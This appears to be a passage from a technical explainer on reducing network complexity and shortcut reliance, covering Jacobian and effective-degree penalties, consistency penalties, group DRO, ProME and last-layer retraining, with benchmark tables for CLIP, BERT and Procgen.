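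They also fine-tuned two sizes of CLIP on ImageNet and tested them on five shifted versions of it, including sketches and photographs that other classifiers get wrong.

| Test set | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/32 with penalty | ViT-B/16 | ViT-B/16 with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 64.21% | 65.37% | 70.89% | 72.04% |
| ImageNet-R | 56.82% | 58.28% | 65.32% | 66.30% |
| ImageNet-A | 20.48% | 22.03% | 36.63% | 39.81% |
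| ImageNet Sketch | 39.08% | 40.46% | 45.45% | 47.53% |
| ObjectNet | 39.62% | 40.41% | 50.14% | 50.76% |
| Average | 44.04% | 45.31% | 53.69% | 55.29% |

Every gain is larger than the standard deviations of the two results being compared, so a complexity penalty can help on out-of-distribution data. The gains don't show that the networks rely less on shortcuts, because these test sets change many things at once instead of isolating a spurious feature. ViT-B/16 also improved on ordinary ImageNet images, from 81.35% to 82.19%, and we would expect a generally better classifier to do somewhat better on the shifted sets too. On the joined MNIST and CIFAR pictures, where the shortcut is known, the penalty made no difference.

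### Results on text and games

For text, the penalty uses blended embeddings. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned BERT nine times on each of three tasks from GLUE:

| Task | BERT | With embedding mixup | With effective-degree penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE (accuracy) | 70.28 ± 1.73 | 70.28 ± 3.07 | 71.12 ± 1.96 |
| MRPC (accuracy) | 86.74 ± 1.06 | 86.30 ± 1.22 | 87.66 ± 0.90 |
| CoLA (correlation × 100) | 62.31 ± 1.01 | 61.04 ± 0.91 | 62.45 ± 1.01 |

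All three gains are smaller than the baseline's variation between runs. Because an average over nine runs varies less than a single run, the MRPC gain is still about two standard errors, which is suggestive. The RTE gain is about one standard error, and the CoLA gain is too small to count as evidence.

The last test was on Procgen, a set of video games with automatically generated levels. Agents trained on 500 levels and then played new ones. With the penalty, their final scores on the new levels were higher in Dodgeball, FruitBot and StarPilot, and they learned faster in Jumper. The researchers penalised only the part of the network that chooses actions, not the part that predicts future reward, because the right prediction can change abruptly, for instance at the edge of a cliff.

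### What the penalty costs and where it must act

A lighter version of the effective-degree penalty uses four sample points per path and half as many paths as there are images in the batch. Labels replace two of the four predictions, so the penalty adds one batch's worth of work per update. The time per pass through CIFAR-10 rose from 6.14 to 9.75 seconds, and fine-tuning CLIP took about twice as long per update. The lighter version reached 90.18% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The heavier version reached the 90.82% shown in the table, using 15 points per path and 256 paths per batch of 256 images, which by the same count adds 13 batches' worth of work per update. Most developers would accept 0.64 points less accuracy to avoid that extra work.

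The placement of the sample points matters more as the degree of the fit rises. With 15 points and a maximum degree of 14, evenly spaced points lowered accuracy to 78.42%, while points clustered near the ends of the interval gave about 90%. Even spacing causes errors in the fit, and the network is penalized for them.

The paths also have to join real images. When Zhang and colleagues drew them between images of random pixels, accuracy was 87.31%, slightly below the baseline. Effective degree measured on such paths had tracked the generalisation gap closely, but in networks trained without the penalty. A network trained with the penalty can presumably become smooth between random-pixel images while staying irregular between real ones.

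### Complexity control without a penalty

Ordinary training already includes several influences that lower complexity, which is one reason why explicit penalties sometimes add so little.

Weight decay is the most direct penalty. In a linear model, the sum of the squared weights equals the geometric complexity, so weight decay penalizes geometric complexity. In a ReLU network, the Jacobian at any input is the product of the weight matrices, with the rows of inactive units set to zero. Smaller weights therefore tend to give a smaller Jacobian, as they did in the MNIST experiment.

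The learning rate works less visibly. Dherin and colleagues start from an earlier result that gradient descent with a step size of h approximately minimises a modified loss:

L + (h/4)·‖∇_w L‖²,

where ∇_w L is the gradient with respect to the weights. Larger steps therefore favour places where the loss changes slowly as the weights change. To connect this to the inputs, consider a network with one output whose first layer computes Wx + b. Let g be the gradient of the output with respect to the result of that layer. The gradient with respect to x is Wᵀg, and the gradient with respect to W and b together has length ‖g‖·√(1 + ‖x‖²). Hence

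‖∇_x f‖² ≤ σ² · ‖∇_{W,b} f‖² / (1 + ‖x‖²),

where σ is the largest factor by which W can stretch a vector. An output that is insensitive to the first layer's weights is also insensitive to the input, unless W is large. Dherin and colleagues prove a version that uses all layers, and it's consistent with their finding that higher learning rates and smaller batches lower geometric complexity. The argument needs further conditions, because pressure on the gradient of the loss doesn't always become pressure on the gradient of the output.

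Data augmentation trains the network to give the same label to a slightly altered image, which discourages sensitivity to that alteration. With a squared-error loss, training on copies with added Gaussian noise adds roughly the Jacobian penalty to the average loss. Shifts and flips change the image only in particular directions in input space, but Novak and colleagues found that they also lowered the Jacobian norm.

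So a developer who suspects overfitting should tune these ordinary settings before adding an explicit penalty. The penalty is most likely to help when the dataset is small or the training recipe is weak, and most likely to harm when the correct function varies rapidly, as it does on some of the tabular datasets.

### A penalty on complexity can favour the shortcut

Suppose the correct output is the core feature c, and a network computes f = a·c + b·s, where s is a spurious feature that equals 3c in the training data. Any a and b with a + 3b = 1 fit the data perfectly. Among these fits, the Jacobian penalty favors the one with the smallest a² + b², which is a = 0.1 and b = 0.3. The spurious feature then supplies 90% of the output, and if s later reverses sign, the output becomes −0.8c. The effective-degree penalty doesn't help either, because all the perfect fits have identical outputs on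 every path between training examples.

A *consistency penalty* targets the reliance itself. It compares each training example x with a copy x′ in which only the spurious feature differs:

R = average of ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖².

If the copy reverses the sign of s, the output changes by 2bs. The penalty is zero only when b = 0, and a perfect fit then requires a = 1, which is the core rule. The penalty needs no group labels, but someone has to identify the spurious feature and be able to edit it. If the edits also alter the core feature, the penalty trains the network to ignore the core feature too.

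Varga and colleagues describe a related method from 1991, TangentProp, which penalises the derivative only in chosen directions, such as the direction in which an image changes when it rotates slightly. This suits small, continuous changes but could fail completely for a switch between two scanners, because a function like sigmoid(10x) can give very different outputs at the two settings while having almost no slope at either.

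### Training for the worst group

If the feature can't be edited, training can use examples where the feature conflicts with the label. Ordinary training gives such examples little weight. If 95% of examples are in a group with an average loss of 0.1 and the other 5% are in a group with an average loss of 2.0, the overall loss is only 0.195. *Group DRO* (group distributionally robust optimisation) instead minimises the largest group loss, which is 2.0 in this case. It needs a group label for every training example, which is often too expensive.

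Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ProME*, infer a substitute for those labels:

1. Train the network briefly in the ordinary way, so that it picks up the shortcut.
2. Compare each example's internal representation with the average for its own class and for the other class. The *margin* is the difference between the two similarities.
3. Split the training set at the median margin. Examples that conflict with the shortcut should mostly land in the low half. In one test they made up 68% of the low half and 1% of the high half.
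4. Continue training with penalties on differences between the halves.
5. Save several versions of the network, retrain the last layer of each on validation data balanced across groups, and keep the version with the best worst-group accuracy.

One of the penalties in step 4 is the variance of the two losses. When the two halves are the same size, the larger loss equals the mean plus the square root of this variance, so lowering both the mean and the variance lowers the larger loss. For example, losses of 0.1 and 0.5 have a mean of 0.3 and a variance of 0.04, and 0.3 + √0.04 = 0.5. This holds for the inferred halves, but it extends to the real groups only if the halves resemble them. If the network hasn't learned the shortcut by the end of step 1, the split may be meaningless.

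Worst-group accuracy averaged 87.0% across Waterbirds, CelebA (hair colour in photographs of celebrities) and CivilComments (toxic online comments), compared with 83.9% for the best competing method that uses the same labels. The figures for competing methods come from their own publications, not from matched runs. Much of the lead comes from CivilComments, which researchers use in two versions with different groups, so a difference of a few points between papers is hard to interpret.

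### Retraining only the last layer

The last step of ProME also works alone. *Deep feature reweighting* freezes all but the last layer of an ordinarily trained network, then retrains that layer on held-out examples with equal numbers from each group. This takes little compute and needs group labels only for the held-out set. It can succeed because a network that relies on a shortcut often computes the core feature too, but gives it too little weight in the last layer. Retraining can't add the core feature if the frozen layers don't compute it.

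Retraining the last layer had sometimes helped even when the held-out data were as unbalanced as the training data. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*. When experiments didn't support their first hypothesis, that seeing new examples was enough to correct the last layer, they varied the size of the minority groups from 5% to 100% of the majority groups, separately for training and retraining. Retraining brought significant gains only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set, and it did harm when the held-out set was worse balanced. Equal groups weren't always best, because on MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, worst-group accuracy fell as the groups approached equal size.

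Methods that seem to avoid group labels balance the groups indirectly. Balancing the classes does this to some extent. *Automatic feature reweighting* goes further by giving each held-out example a weight proportional to e^(−γp), where p is the probability the original network assigned to the correct class. With γ = 4, an example with p = 0.1 counts about 25 times as much as one with p = 0.9. Examples with a low p disproportionately conflict with the shortcut, but they also include mislabelled examples, which receive the same boost.

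| Method | What it retrains | What it needs besides class labels |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency penalty | whole network | an edited copy of each training example |
| Group DRO | whole network | group labels for all training examples |
| ProME | whole network, then last layer | group labels for the validation set |
| Deep feature reweighting | last layer | group labels for the held-out set |
| Automatic feature reweighting | last layer | group labels only to choose settings |
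| Class-balanced retraining | last layer | nothing |

All of these methods can lower accuracy where the spurious feature still predicts the label, as the doctors' ink marks may in the clinic that produced the photographs. The methods that use group labels protect only against the features that define the groups. In UrbanCars, a network trained on data balanced only by background could still rely on the accompanying object.

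### A penalised score is weaker evidence

When a network has been trained with a penalty on its score, a low score mainly confirms that the penalty worked. The correlations between complexity and the generalisation gap come from networks that weren't trained to lower the score, and a penalty introduces new ways to lower it. For instance, scaling down the logits can lower both the Jacobian norm and the effective degree without changing any prediction.

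Ranking networks by Jacobian norm can fail to predict which is more accurate. On MNIST, the network trained with the Jacobian penalty had less than a quarter of the norm of the one trained with weight decay, but it was no more accurate. Szymkowiak and colleagues found a similar mismatch after adversarial training, which reduced the Jacobian norm far more than it reduced the output's movement under noise.

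How much this happens depends on the model. Varga and colleagues found no staircases in their networks. Karakasis and Sidiropoulos consistently found that penalising the Dirichlet energy of their tensor-product models over the whole input space concentrated the variation around the training points, where it does the most damage. On each of six datasets, the best tensor-product model used their local version of the penalty rather than the whole-space one. In the same comparison, the best neural network used a Jacobian penalty on only two of the six datasets.

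A developer should check a penalised network with a measure that was not used in its training. After a Jacobian or effective-degree penalty, fresh test examples are the best check. If those are scarce, the developer can use region counts or foreign-class coverage, which don't depend on the scale of the logits, though nobody has established how well they rank penalised networks. After a consistency penalty, the test should use a different kind of edit from the one used in training, because a network can learn to ignore the grey box that covered a tag and still respond to the tag. After group-robust training, the developer should measure final accuracy on group-labelled examples that were not used to fit the last layer or choose the checkpoint. ProME fits and ranks its last layers on the same validation set, so the winning validation score is likely to be too high, and only the separate test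 set gives a fair estimate.
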